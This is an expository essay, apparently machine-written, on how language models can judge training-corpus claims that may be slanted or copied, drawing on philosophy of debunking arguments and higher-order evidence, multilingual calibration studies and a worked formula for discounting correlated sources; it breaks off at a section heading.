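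Software can remove copies before a model sees them, so the model doesn't need a warning. When Metales and colleagues showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies, it accepted 9% of inserted false claims, down from between 57% and 67%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 points. Reworded copies are harder to detect. Their text-matching program linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original, but none of 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. A second program, which checked whether a report named any new people or places, caught most of the rewrites. But it recognised only 17% of the reports that journalists had derived from a shared source in the ordinary way, so much of the copying in real news would still go undetected.

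Models can also mistake a source's style for quality. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a figure. One source described a sound method but reported impossible statistics. In one case it claimed to know a customer retention rate to within 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400, a margin more than fifty times too small. The models nearly always spotted the error when they saw that claim alone. In the discussion, impossible statistics still had about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones had.

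Telling the models to check the numbers made them rely less on valid statistics as well as impossible ones. Claude Opus 4.5 came closest to distinguishing the two. When it was given a checklist of the exact errors to look for, its reliance on the source fell by 0.39 for impossible statistics and by 0.18 for valid ones, on a scale where 1 means adopting the source's figure outright. Users could seldom write such a checklist, because they would need to know the errors in advance.

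*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes the weight a model gives to a statement even when nothing confirms the attribution, so anyone who controls the text can increase that weight by falsely citing a better source. Models in the same study were also more likely to adopt an outside error when it matched a wrong answer they already found plausible. A model is therefore most likely to accept mistakes from a retrieved page that shares the slant of its training corpus.

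## Whether "you only believe that because of your training data" is a good argument

A user who doubts a model's answer may object that the model only believes it because of its training data. People say the same to one another, for example by telling a socialist that she only holds her views because her parents were socialists. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it attacks a belief by pointing to where the belief came from. Applied to a language model, it has three premises:

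1. The model holds the claim because documents in its corpus state it.
2. The documents would have stated it even if it were false.
3. A belief formed in this way loses its support.

The conclusion is that the model has lost its reason for believing the claim, which may still be true. Information that removes the support for a belief without showing the belief to be false is called an *undercutting defeater*. *Debunking Debunking* (Bourget and Mendelovici, 2023) gives the example of Carlos, who decides that Bob is a good student because Bob got an A in Alice's class, then learns that Alice gives everyone an A. Bob may still be a good student, but the grade no longer gives Carlos a reason to think so.

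The first premise is true of almost everything a model learned in pretraining, including that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If that premise were enough by itself to reject a belief, the model would have to give up nearly all its beliefs, so the argument depends on the other two premises.

### Would the documents have said it anyway?

The second premise is false for the claim that 17 × 24 = 408. People often work out products like this, and a wrong answer would soon cause errors in someone's accounts. If the right answer were different, the documents would almost certainly give that answer instead. The model can also check the answer by adding 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. It learned this method from its corpus too, but the method gives right answers even for numbers that no document has multiplied.

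A measured constant is less secure. In 1913 Robert Millikan published a value for the electron's charge, based on how charged oil drops rose and fell. It was about 0.6% too low, mainly because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Physicists relied on it until the 1930s, when X-ray measurements gave a higher value. A model trained on physics books from the 1920s would have learned the error. But if the electron's charge had been twice as large, Millikan's drops would have moved differently and the books would have given a much larger number. The second premise was therefore true only of the last digits of his figure, not of its rough size.

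"Who owns a disputed territory?" can mean who controls it or who has a legal right to it. Foreign reporters, residents and satellite photographs provide evidence about who controls Crimea, because what they show would change if control changed. Russian and Ukrainian state outlets each describe the peninsula in their own government's terms, and would probably do so whatever the law was, so counting their articles doesn't show who has the legal right to it. Russia's 1994 promise to respect Ukraine's existing borders is better evidence, because it counts as an admission against Russia's later interest. So is the UN General Assembly's 2014 vote affirming those borders by 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions.

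The argument is strongest against a claim that a country's people admire their leader when the leader controls the press, because the press will print the claim whether or not it is true. Opinion polls may not help, because people who fear the police may tell pollsters they admire the leader even if they don't. The claim has much better support in a country where newspapers can print that the leader is unpopular. Whether the second premise is true therefore depends on who wrote the documents as well as on the subject.

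### Cohen's worry about Oxford

Philosophers have debated the third premise through the case of the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, which *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) examines at length. In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later realised that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. The distinction separates sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from those that are true because of how the world is, such as "some bachelors are tall". Cohen found the pattern disturbing, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

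The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin saw nothing to worry about. He thought that if Cohen had good arguments for the distinction, he still had them after noticing the pattern, and could feel lucky that his education had led him to the right answer. Vavova objects that this reasoning would let people ignore even the most damning evidence of their own mistakes. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should start to doubt it, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital.

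One could also dismiss the worry by saying that reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so Cohen would have been rational at either university. Vavova replies that bias or wishful thinking can still make people fall short of their own standards, and that an influence on a belief can be a sign that this has happened.

The philosopher Roger White argued that Cohen's worry is about disagreement. To test this, he imagined a Harvard with no graduate students, where Cohen still had good reason to think that any students would have rejected the distinction. White granted that this would undermine Cohen's belief, but still attributed the worry to disagreement. Vavova answers that an influence can be worrying even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone, their agreement would not make their beliefs more reliable.

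Her answer matters for language models, which may all share an error. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) points out that modern models are closely related despite their differences, because they all learned from the web, either directly or through text that other models wrote. Even if every other model agrees with a claim, an AI still has reason to ask where they all learned it.

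### Possible error and probable error

Vavova bases her own answer on an imagined experiment. You watch a video and then read some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. You find the data convincing and buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say that the video contained hidden cues for half the participants, and that everyone who saw the cues found the data compelling. They can't tell you which group you were in.

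You can't answer, "Pet therapy works, and I believe it works, so luckily I wasn't in that group." An experimenter could use almost the same words to dismiss the thought that she had been primed. Hidden cues may have influenced her too, but she has no particular reason to think so, whereas you know there is an even chance that they influenced you. Vavova makes the same contrast between a friend who remarks over coffee that you might both be brains in vats, which was always possible, and one who confesses to having tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat, which makes it as likely as not that your brain is in one.

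Waight and colleagues present evidence that commercial models describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English, which gives a reason to expect error on that subject in at least one of the two languages. The general claim "Your training data might be biased" doesn't identify a particular subject on which to expect error.

Vavova's principle is that people must revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it does not rest on the belief or the arguments for it. How far to revise, and in which direction, depends on how the influence affected the belief, and sometimes nobody can tell how it did.

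On this principle, Cohen probably should have lost confidence. He thought that Oxford and Harvard were equally good at training philosophers, so nothing apart from the disputed arguments suggested that the mistake was Harvard's. He could have kept his belief if he had known, for example, that W. V. Quine, the distinction's leading critic at Harvard, was so charismatic that students believed whatever he taught, while A. J. Ayer at Oxford was dull.

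A model can use reasons of this kind. Suppose its Chinese and English training texts differ on how popular a Chinese leader is. The Chinese government's control of newspapers is a reason to give the Chinese text less weight on this question, however popular the leader actually is.

Vavova rejects a stricter principle, under which people must also revise any belief that they have no independent reason to think reliable. It would leave them with almost no beliefs, because nobody can show that they aren't dreaming without relying on beliefs that would be in doubt if they were. But her more lenient principle also lets people keep faulty beliefs when there is no evidence of the fault. If a censor had removed every sign of dissent from a corpus, along with every sign of the censorship, a model trained on it could keep all its beliefs because it would have no independent reason to doubt them.

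### Asking how probable the evidence was

Bourget and Mendelovici replace the question of where a belief came from with one about probability. Let *P* be the belief and *J* the evidence for it. The evidence supports the belief only if

*p*(*J* | *P*) > *p*(*J* | not-*P*)

Evidence supports a claim only if its likelihood ratio is above 1. When Carlos learns that Alice gives everyone an A, he learns that the ratio for Bob's grade is exactly 1. In most real cases, such a discovery only weakens the evidence. Bourget and Mendelovici think justification comes in degrees, so a government newspaper's report with a ratio of 1.1 still provides a little support.

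This test also works better for the multiplication example. It is hard to say what documents would have stated if 17 × 24 had not been 408, because the product could not have been anything else. But someone who hasn't yet worked it out can judge that documents are much more likely to give 408 if that is the right answer. Bourget and Mendelovici note that people often have to set aside what they know in this way. For example, a man who holds no lottery tickets can still work out what his chance of winning would be if he held half of them.

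On their account, the origin of a belief matters only for what it reveals about the evidence. They imagine that a random cosmic event gave a girl named Gabby an unshakeable belief that ripe Gala apples are red. She grows up, sees many red Gala apples, and then learns about the event. Her belief is still justified, because the apples she has seen are good evidence for it even though they didn't cause it. In the same way, a model may have learned the product of two numbers from an unreliable website and can still justify the answer by doing the multiplication.

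They also show that a chain of reasoning can fail when every step is sound. Ariadne hears that Vera got an A+ in Fred's class, infers that Vera is a good student, and concludes that a graduate programme will admit her. Then she learns that Fred is involved in admissions and tends to block his best students. The grade is still a sign of a good student, and good students are still more likely to get in, but the grade is no longer a reason to expect that Vera will. So a user can fairly object to a model's conclusion even if no single step is wrong.

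Many charges of bias justify some worry but are too weak to justify giving up a belief. One philosophical proposal calls these grey cases and recommends looking again. For instance, Waight and colleagues found official wording in Chinese web text. This is a weak reason for a model to doubt what it learned in Chinese about the safety of a particular dam, but it is a reason to check. The model could search for the origin of the claim, look for engineers' reports on the dam, or pass the evidence to a reviewer who had not read the same articles. If nearly every document on the dam turned out to copy one ministry press release, the model should stop relying on them.

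### Judging a corpus with what it taught

An obvious objection to these checks is that they use one part of the corpus to judge another. A model may treat Chinese newspapers as unreliable because the government controls them, but it learned about that control from its corpus too, perhaps mostly from English text.

The philosopher William Alston called this kind of problem *epistemic circularity*, which means defending a source of beliefs with beliefs from that same source. To show that eyesight is reliable, you might compare what you saw on many occasions with what was really there, but you would have to look to find out what was there. The argument is not circular in the usual sense, because "eyesight is reliable" is not one of its premises. Alston thought it could even justify its conclusion, provided eyesight is in fact reliable. But it can't settle a dispute, because someone who believes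 in crystal balls could defend the ball in the same way, by consulting it about its own record.

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship on the open sea. They can replace any plank while standing on the others, but they can't replace all the planks at once. A model can likewise use what it knows about censorship, statistics and history to judge what it learned about a particular leader.

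Vavova argues in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* that a doubt about everything also removes the grounds for the doubt. She is discussing the claim that people's moral beliefs are probably mistaken because evolution shaped them to help people survive and reproduce. To reach that conclusion, you have to think that what is right differs from what helps people reproduce, which requires some idea of what is right. The argument's defenders therefore can't show that evolution made your moral beliefs mistaken unless they allow you a few of them, such as that pain is bad, and you can then use those to correct the others. Vavova compares doubting every moral belief at once to asking whether two sealed boxes contain the same sort of thing while refusing to say anything about what is inside.

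Vavova argues that even recognising a bad method requires background knowledge. Someone who tries to identify the 19th US president by drawing one of 45 names from a hat has only about a 2% chance of being right, and one might think people can see this without knowing anything about the subject. But that judgement depends on knowing, for example, that no magnet pulls the right name toward the hand.

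A *blanket challenge*, the claim that everything a model learned is unreliable, faces the same difficulty. A user who makes it seriously probably has grounds, such as studies of state media or of who edits Wikipedia. The model can assess those studies only if it trusts some of what it learned about newspapers and statistics. It can then use that knowledge to separate the more reliable parts of its corpus from the less reliable ones.

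This defence has limits. It doesn't show that the corpus is accurate, just as Vavova doesn't claim to show that people's moral beliefs are true. It also doesn't work for subjects on which the corpus contains evidence against itself. The study by Vickers and colleagues belongs to the same medical literature as the acupuncture trials it casts doubt on, and a model can't dismiss it on that ground. The user may also have seen things that the corpus doesn't record. Vavova says that if an optometrist suspects you are colour-blind, you can't answer that the chair is blue and looks blue to you. Similarly, a model can't answer a user's first-hand evidence by repeating the documents in dispute.

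### Checks from outside the documents

Some evidence depends less than the corpus does on what its writers believed:

- **Calculation.** A model can run a program, and the result doesn't depend on how many people have written down a different answer. The model can still set up the wrong calculation.
- **Measurement.** A thermometer responds to the temperature of the water, whatever textbooks say about its boiling point. A model needs access to the instrument, or a user who can report the reading.
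- **Conflict between languages.** If Russian and Ukrainian text give different dates for the same event, at least one date is wrong. The conflict doesn't show which, and agreement may only mean that one text is a translation of the other.
- **Predictions that came true.** Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return around 1758, and an astronomer saw it that December, after Halley's death. People tend to repeat successful predictions and forget failed ones, so a fair check needs the full record.
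- **Documents retrieved afresh.** A search can find court records, registries and reports that are newer than the corpus. It adds little if it only returns more pages copied from the same source.

None of these checks is completely independent, because the model uses knowledge from its corpus to interpret the results. But an error can survive a check only if it affects both the check and the corpus, which is less likely when the check is a thermometer reading than when it is another web page. The next section gives a formula for how far to discount the documents themselves.

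### What a model from 1913 could have noticed

Researchers have begun to train models only on text written before a certain date. Readers today know many of the mistakes in that text, so they can ask which ones a model could have detected from that text alone. Economic historians at the University of Zurich built one such family, Ranke-4B. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents similar models for Polish, the Zurich models have 4 billion parameters, were trained on 80 billion tokens, and have cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946.

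A modern model is a poor substitute, because its training data includes how past disputes ended. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test of an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters on five scientific disputes, two of them invented. The model had to identify which of two competing accounts reinterpreted the existing findings, as Einstein did with equations that Lorentz had explained by an aether. It was right in 87% of 60 trials with the real names, but in only 48% with other names, about the same as guessing. In most cases its answers seem to have come from memorised outcomes instead of the arguments. It got Einstein and Lorentz right every time, even with the names replaced, perhaps because the physics was familiar from its training data.

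Asking a modern model to imitate the past has not worked well either. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that including examples of period prose in the prompt did not make a model write in that style. Further training on such prose produced text that an automated judge could not distinguish from authentic period prose, but people still could.

Models with an early cutoff seem to lack most later knowledge. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. The model assigned lower probability to descriptions of historical events after 1913 than to descriptions of earlier ones, while a modern model's probabilities stayed fairly level across the whole period. Levine and colleagues saw a similar drop with talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931.

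The separation is imperfect. Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and gave some details of the Second World War, because the filter had missed a few later documents. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) mentions a collection of Chinese texts intended to end before 1424, in which the compiler found eighteenth-century editorial additions in 19% of the documents. A model trained on such a collection learns the additions along with the original text, and may be unable to tell them apart.

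A model could detect an error in its training corpus from the corpus alone only if the error left traces there. In 1913 Newton's law of gravity was one of the best-supported claims in science, but astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than the law predicts. A careful reader of the science of the time could have learned that something was wrong, though not that Einstein would explain it in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

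A corpus can also contain evidence of its own political slant. Around 1900, many British books presented British rule as a benefit to India. In *Poverty and Un-British Rule in India* (1901), Dadabhai Naoroji used the government's own statistics to argue that Britain was draining the country's wealth. A model trained on both kinds of book could have compared their claims with the official figures, though it would have seen praise for British rule far more often than criticism.

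Little research shows whether a model would notice such contradictions. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model trained on text from before 1900, then rewarded for working out why its physics could not explain observations such as the photoelectric effect. The model scored 0.58 on a physics test. But its developers already knew which observations mattered, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to pick them out from many other puzzling results. Talkie does worse than an otherwise identical model trained on the modern web, partly because software made many errors in transcribing the old pages. If Talkie failed to notice a contradiction, the cause might be its limited ability rather than its corpus.

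There is better evidence that such models can use information from outside their corpus. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a computer language from 1991, and asked them to write new ones. The models solved some of the problems, though only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, talkie was shown a program that encoded text with a cipher, and it wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus.

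Some errors would have been very hard to find without outside information. In 1923 the zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and textbooks repeated the figure for about thirty years. A model trained on text up to 1946 would have found near-complete agreement on it. The one small trace of the correct number was Painter's 1921 remark that his clearest slides showed 46, but nothing marked that remark as more reliable than his later count. Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan published the correct number in 1956, after using a method that spread the chromosomes apart for counting.

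## Setting confidence when the sources may share an error

Vavova's principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have reason to think it mistaken. A model that answers questions has to turn the strength of that reason into a degree of confidence. Hedging every answer equally wouldn't help, because readers need to know that a claim about the boiling point of water is much better supported than one about a dictator's popularity.

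### What calibration measures

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Researchers often measure departures from this with the *expected calibration error*. They group the answers by confidence and find the gap in each group between the confidence and the share that were right. Then they average the gaps, giving each group a weight equal to its share of the answers. Here is an invented test with 100 answers:

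| Stated confidence | Answers | Marked right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 30 | 27 | 90% | 5 points |

The calibration error is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.5 percentage points.

A model's confidence can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and states 30% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error is near zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure *discrimination*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

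### When the answer key shares the slant

An answer in the table counts as right if it matches the tester's answer key. Suppose the questions were about one country, and the tester took the key from that country's official newspapers. An independent check then shows that 12 of the 27 answers marked right in the last row are false. They matched the key because the model had learned the same official claims. Only 15 of the 30 answers in that row are true, so the gap there is 45 points and the calibration error is 16.5 points instead of 4.5.

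The tester could not have detected the problem from the original score. Similarly, a biology exam from 1946 would have marked 48 as the correct number of human chromosomes, and a model trained on the textbooks of the time would have seemed justified in assigning that answer a probability close to 1.

A better answer key comes from a source, such as a measurement or a court record, that doesn't share the corpus's errors. Questions about the future are useful too, because the corpus can't already contain the outcome. But the tester still needs a trustworthy report of what happened, which is hard to get for an election in a country that falsifies its results.

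### Confidence in different languages

Good average calibration can hide poor calibration in one language. Suppose a model answers 900 questions in English and 100 in Swahili, all with 80% confidence. It gets 738 right in English (82%) and 62 in Swahili (62%). That makes 800 out of 1,000, so its overall calibration error is zero, although it is 18 points too confident in Swahili. Similarly, a good calibration score on geography can hide overconfidence about disputed borders.

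*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied eight families of models in over 100 languages. On an exam in 15 languages, Llama 3's calibration error was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the others. The gap between English and the other languages was only 1.6 points for Qwen3, perhaps because its developers trained it on 119 languages. Its predecessor Qwen2.5, trained on 29 languages, had a gap of 5.5 points.

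Llama 3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. A rule to lower confidence outside English would have helped Aya but made Llama 3 even more underconfident.

Llama 3 also had a lower calibration error in Yoruba (8.2%) than in French (13.9%), although it answered only 27% of the Yoruba questions correctly, compared with 51% of the French ones. Random guessing among the four options would have scored 25%. A model can therefore have a low calibration error while getting most questions wrong, if its confidence is suitably low.

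Grimbly tested seven models on exam questions translated into 16 African languages. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. To keep its error rate no higher than in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions and would have to pass the rest to a person. Rescaling the confidence figures improved calibration but did not raise that share, because the answers stayed in the same order of confidence. Difficulty may explain part of the gap. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched the African languages, discrimination in English was almost as poor.

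Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that calibration still varied with language after they allowed for accuracy. Of the seven widely spoken languages tested, models were best calibrated in English, although the difference from French was not statistically significant. On multiple-choice questions, the percentages models wrote in their answers were less well calibrated than the probabilities they assigned internally to the options.

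Post-training can make the problem worse. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that training on example instructions in widely used languages raised models' confidence even in languages with little text, with little or no gain in accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o worded its answers with strong certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin.

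Neither Grimbly nor Terranova and colleagues tested models with more than 32 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may do better. These studies also provide little evidence about slant. Most of them used translations of the same questions with the same answer key for every language, and Terranova and colleagues chose questions that need no cultural or regional knowledge. Such tests would miss most false claims that a government had spread through text in one language.

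### A formula for discounting

When there is no trustworthy answer key, a model can still estimate how much the corpus's support for a claim is worth. Let *s* be the probability that reporting on the claim is slanted in its favour, so that the corpus would assert it whether or not it is true. Assume that sound reporting asserts 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, and that slanted reporting asserts 95% of both. A true claim then appears with probability 0.95 either way. A false claim appears with probability 0.05(1 − *s*) + 0.95*s*, which simplifies to 0.05 + 0.9*s*. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

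likelihood ratio = 0.95/(0.05 + 0.9*s*)

| *s* | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

A one-in-ten chance of slant more than doubles the chance of error, from 5% to 13%. If slant is certain, the report is no evidence, and confidence stays at its starting point of 50%. If the claim seemed 10% likely beforehand instead of 50%, a report with *s* = 0.1 would raise it to 43%.

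This discount is needed only when the sources are biased in favour of the claim. If their bias would have led them to suppress the claim, its appearance is good evidence for it, for the same reason that historians trust admissions that go against the speaker's own interest.

Now suppose that *n* documents assert the claim. Assume that any slant affects all of them, and that otherwise their errors are independent. The likelihood ratio becomes

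1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/19*ⁿ*)

With *s* = 0.1, the ratio is 6.8 for one document, 9.8 for two and 9.99 for three. It never exceeds 10, so a million documents give only 91% confidence. The limit remains even if sound reporting never asserts a false claim. Slant could still produce one, so the ratio stays near 1/*s* at most. The effective number of sources has a similar ceiling.

One independent source can raise confidence above 91%, which the million documents can't do. If it is as accurate as sound reporting and has no slant, its agreement multiplies the ratio by 19, from 10 to 190, and raises confidence to 99.5%. If it denies the claim, it divides the ratio by 19 and confidence falls to 34%. Even if the source has its own one-in-ten chance of slant, for unrelated reasons, its agreement raises confidence to 98.5%.

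### When unanimity is suspicious

In some cases, more agreement should make a reader less confident. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated this effect for witnesses at a police line-up. They assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed that 1% of line-ups are badly biased, for example because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that 90% of witnesses then pick the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three.

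Witnesses at a fair line-up often fail to recognise a guilty person, so a long run of unanimous identifications is more likely to come from a biased line-up. Gunn and colleagues point to a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if the judges condemned him unanimously.

The discounting formula assumes that sound and slanted reporting are equally likely to assert a true claim, so confidence levels off instead of falling. That assumption is reasonable for the boiling point of water, on which honest writers agree, but less so for a leader's record in office, on which they usually differ. If every document praises the leader, the agreement is a sign of slant, and the model should raise *s*.

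The limit of 1/*s* also assumes that slanted reporting carries no information. If censored newspapers are even slightly more likely to print a true claim than a false one, and each decides separately what to print, enough of them printing the same claim could justify high confidence in it. Copies of one press release could not, because they all reflect a single decision.

### Estimating *s* for a particular claim

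Using a single value of *s* for the whole corpus would make a model too doubtful of claims about arithmetic and too trusting of claims about dictators. To estimate *s* for one claim, the model can ask whether the claim is politically sensitive, what consequences a writer would have faced for denying it, and whether outsiders could measure the answer themselves. The values of *s* below are illustrative, and each confidence is the level that many agreeing documents would justify if the model started at even odds.

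| Claim | Grounds for the estimate | *s* | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water boils at about 100°C at sea level | Nobody gains from an error, and anyone can check | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| A city has two million people | Officials may want a higher count, but outsiders can estimate it from satellite images | 0.1 | 91% |
| A government's new dam is safe | Engineers who object may lose their jobs, and few outsiders have inspected it | 0.4 | 71% |
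| People admire a leader who controls the press | Critics go to prison, and polls are unreliable | 0.9 | 53% |

Past cases can make such estimates less arbitrary. Suppose investigators later identified 50 false official claims from a country, and its newspapers had printed 20 of them as fact. That is 40%, so 0.05 + 0.9*s* = 0.4 and *s* is about 0.39. If the newspapers print another official claim of the same kind as fact, an AI that starts from even odds should be about 70% confident in it. The estimate could still be off, because investigators may choose claims that already look doubtful.

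Waight and colleagues measured the share of documents in Chinese web text that copy official wording, but that share is not an estimate of *s*. Writers who copied nothing may also have been afraid to contradict the government, and a claim in copied text may be one that the newspapers would have dropped if it were false.

A model will often be unsure of *s*. For a single claim, it can use the average, which is 0.3 if *s* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, because the probability that a false claim appears is linear in *s*. The uncertainty matters more for a set of claims. A model that is 75% confident in each of a hundred claims from the same newspapers may expect about 25 errors, but if the newspapers are less reliable than it thought, far more of the claims will be wrong.

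### Shifting an estimate or widening it

Discounting the newspapers' reports for slant moves the model's confidence in a claim back towards where it was before the reports, but no lower. To conclude that the claim is probably false, the model needs evidence against it, such as an independent source that denies it or signs that the newspapers print such claims more often when they are false.

Numerical estimates work in a similar way. Suppose a ministry reports a harvest of 10 million tonnes. If foreign inspectors found that its earlier reports were consistently about 25% too high, the model should lower its estimate to 8 million. If the earlier reports were too high as often as too low, it should keep 10 million and give a wider range. If it knows only that the ministry has a motive to exaggerate, it should extend the range further down than up. That lowers the middle of the range a little,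 but a motive alone doesn't show how large the exaggeration is.

The wider range should cover both the random error and the uncertainty about the slant. If these are unrelated and have typical sizes of 3% and 10%, the typical total error is √(3² + 10²), or about 10.4%. More reports from the same ministry would barely narrow the range, because they would reduce the random error but not the uncertainty about the slant.

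### Matching confidence to expected reliability

The formula discounts the documents. A model could instead start from how often its own answers to similar questions are right. Roger White discussed this idea in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), where he asked whether people should treat their own beliefs like thermometer readings. If a thermometer is right only half the time, and you have nothing else to go on, you should be 50% confident in its reading. Sliwa and Horowitz point out in *Respecting All The Evidence* that White suggested a principle of this kind but did not defend it.

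*A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (Schoenfield 2015) explains the view with a standard example. A pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns her that the thin air at her altitude can impair her reasoning without her noticing, and that pilots who do such calculations there are right only 50% of the time. It seems her confidence should drop to 50%. She can't reply, "I have enough fuel, and that's what I concluded, so I must be one of the lucky ones," because she has to set aside her calculation when judging her own reliability.

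If a person's confidence should match their reliability, say 50%, Schoenfield asks which proposition that confidence should apply to. One option is the conclusion the person reached, but she objects that this makes rationality too easy. In a case from Sliwa and Horowitz, two doctors, Anton and Anna, study the same evidence, which favours dose B. Anton concludes that B is right, while Anna misreads the evidence and concludes that A is. Both then learn that they may have eaten mushrooms that leave doctors right only 60% of the time. If each is 60% confident in their own conclusion, both are fully rational under this principle, even though Anna made a mistake.

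Sliwa and Horowitz therefore propose that Anna should be 60% confident in whichever answer the evidence really supports, which is B. Schoenfield replies that this abandons the comparison with a thermometer, because people put their confidence in the thermometer's reading, not in whatever the temperature really is. The proposal also requires Anna to see what the evidence supports, which she has reason to think she can't do.

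Schoenfield adds that a related rule can correct the same error twice. A parent is 80% confident that their child will win a dance competition, then learns that they always overestimate their children's chances by 20 points. They infer that the evidence supports 60%. A rule of going 20 points below what the evidence supports would then lower their confidence to 40%, which is clearly too low.

Critics also object that setting evidence aside at all makes rationality too easy, because it seems to excuse earlier mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, David Christensen replies that someone in Anna's position can respond correctly to the warning and still be less rational overall than someone who made no mistake. Schoenfield suggests returning to the first option, in which people put their confidence in the conclusion they reached, but treating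 it only as a guide to what to do next with that conclusion, which leaves open whether the evidence supported the conclusion. This reading suits a language model well, because the model can lower its confidence in an answer based on its record on similar questions, and an evaluator can separately check whether the documents supported the answer.

Some philosophers reject lowering confidence in response to a warning about faulty reasoning, because thin air may impair a pilot's judgment but doesn't change how much fuel she has. Schoenfield (2018) argues in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* that the usual way of deriving rules of belief from the goal of accuracy supports this steadfast position. Ignoring such warnings is good advice for a perfect reasoner, since heeding them could only lead her away from the right answer. But a developer can't assume that a model will reason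 perfectly, just as a pilot choosing a policy before take-off can't assume that she will reason perfectly at altitude.

A slanted corpus can both give a model bad evidence and impair its judgement of evidence, two problems that these debates separate. In *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, Ye contrasts a detective who learns that someone planted the fingerprints with one who learns that a drug has impaired their judgement. Planted fingerprints are no longer evidence against the suspect, whoever examines them. The drug doesn't weaken the fingerprints as evidence, but it gives the detective a reason to doubt their own reading of them. False official claims in a corpus are like planted fingerprints, and the discounting formula accounts for them. But the model also learned from the corpus which sources to trust and which arguments sound convincing, so its judgement may be impaired too.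 A record of its past answers would reflect both problems.

A model shouldn't simply set its confidence from its track record and then lower it for slanted sources. Suppose its answers about one country's politics, made without any discount for slant, have been right 70% of the time. That figure already includes the errors that came from slanted documents, so starting from 70% and then discounting for slant would count those errors twice. Instead, the model could discount the documents first and then check how often the resulting answers are right.

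A track record used to set confidence has to cover questions similar to the one at hand. A model that is right 90% of the time overall may be right much less often about a closed trial, and almost always right about simple multiplication. The record also has to be scored against an independent answer key. Sliwa and Horowitz imagine Anton staying highly confident in every dose he chose. Looking back, he would count each choice as correct and conclude that the mushrooms hadn't affected him, without independently checking any dose. A developer makes the same mistake by scoring a model against a key drawn from the same slanted sources the model was trained on.

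## Correcting for slant without overcorrecting

Correcting for slant means changing the answer itself, not just lowering confidence in it. Suppose slanted text leads a model to overestimate a city's population by 200,000. Subtracting 100,000 halves the error, and subtracting 200,000 removes it. Subtracting more than 200,000 is an *overcorrection*, which makes the estimate too low. At 400,000 the estimate is as wrong as it was originally, and beyond that it is worse. A correction helps only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the original error.

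### Asking in several languages

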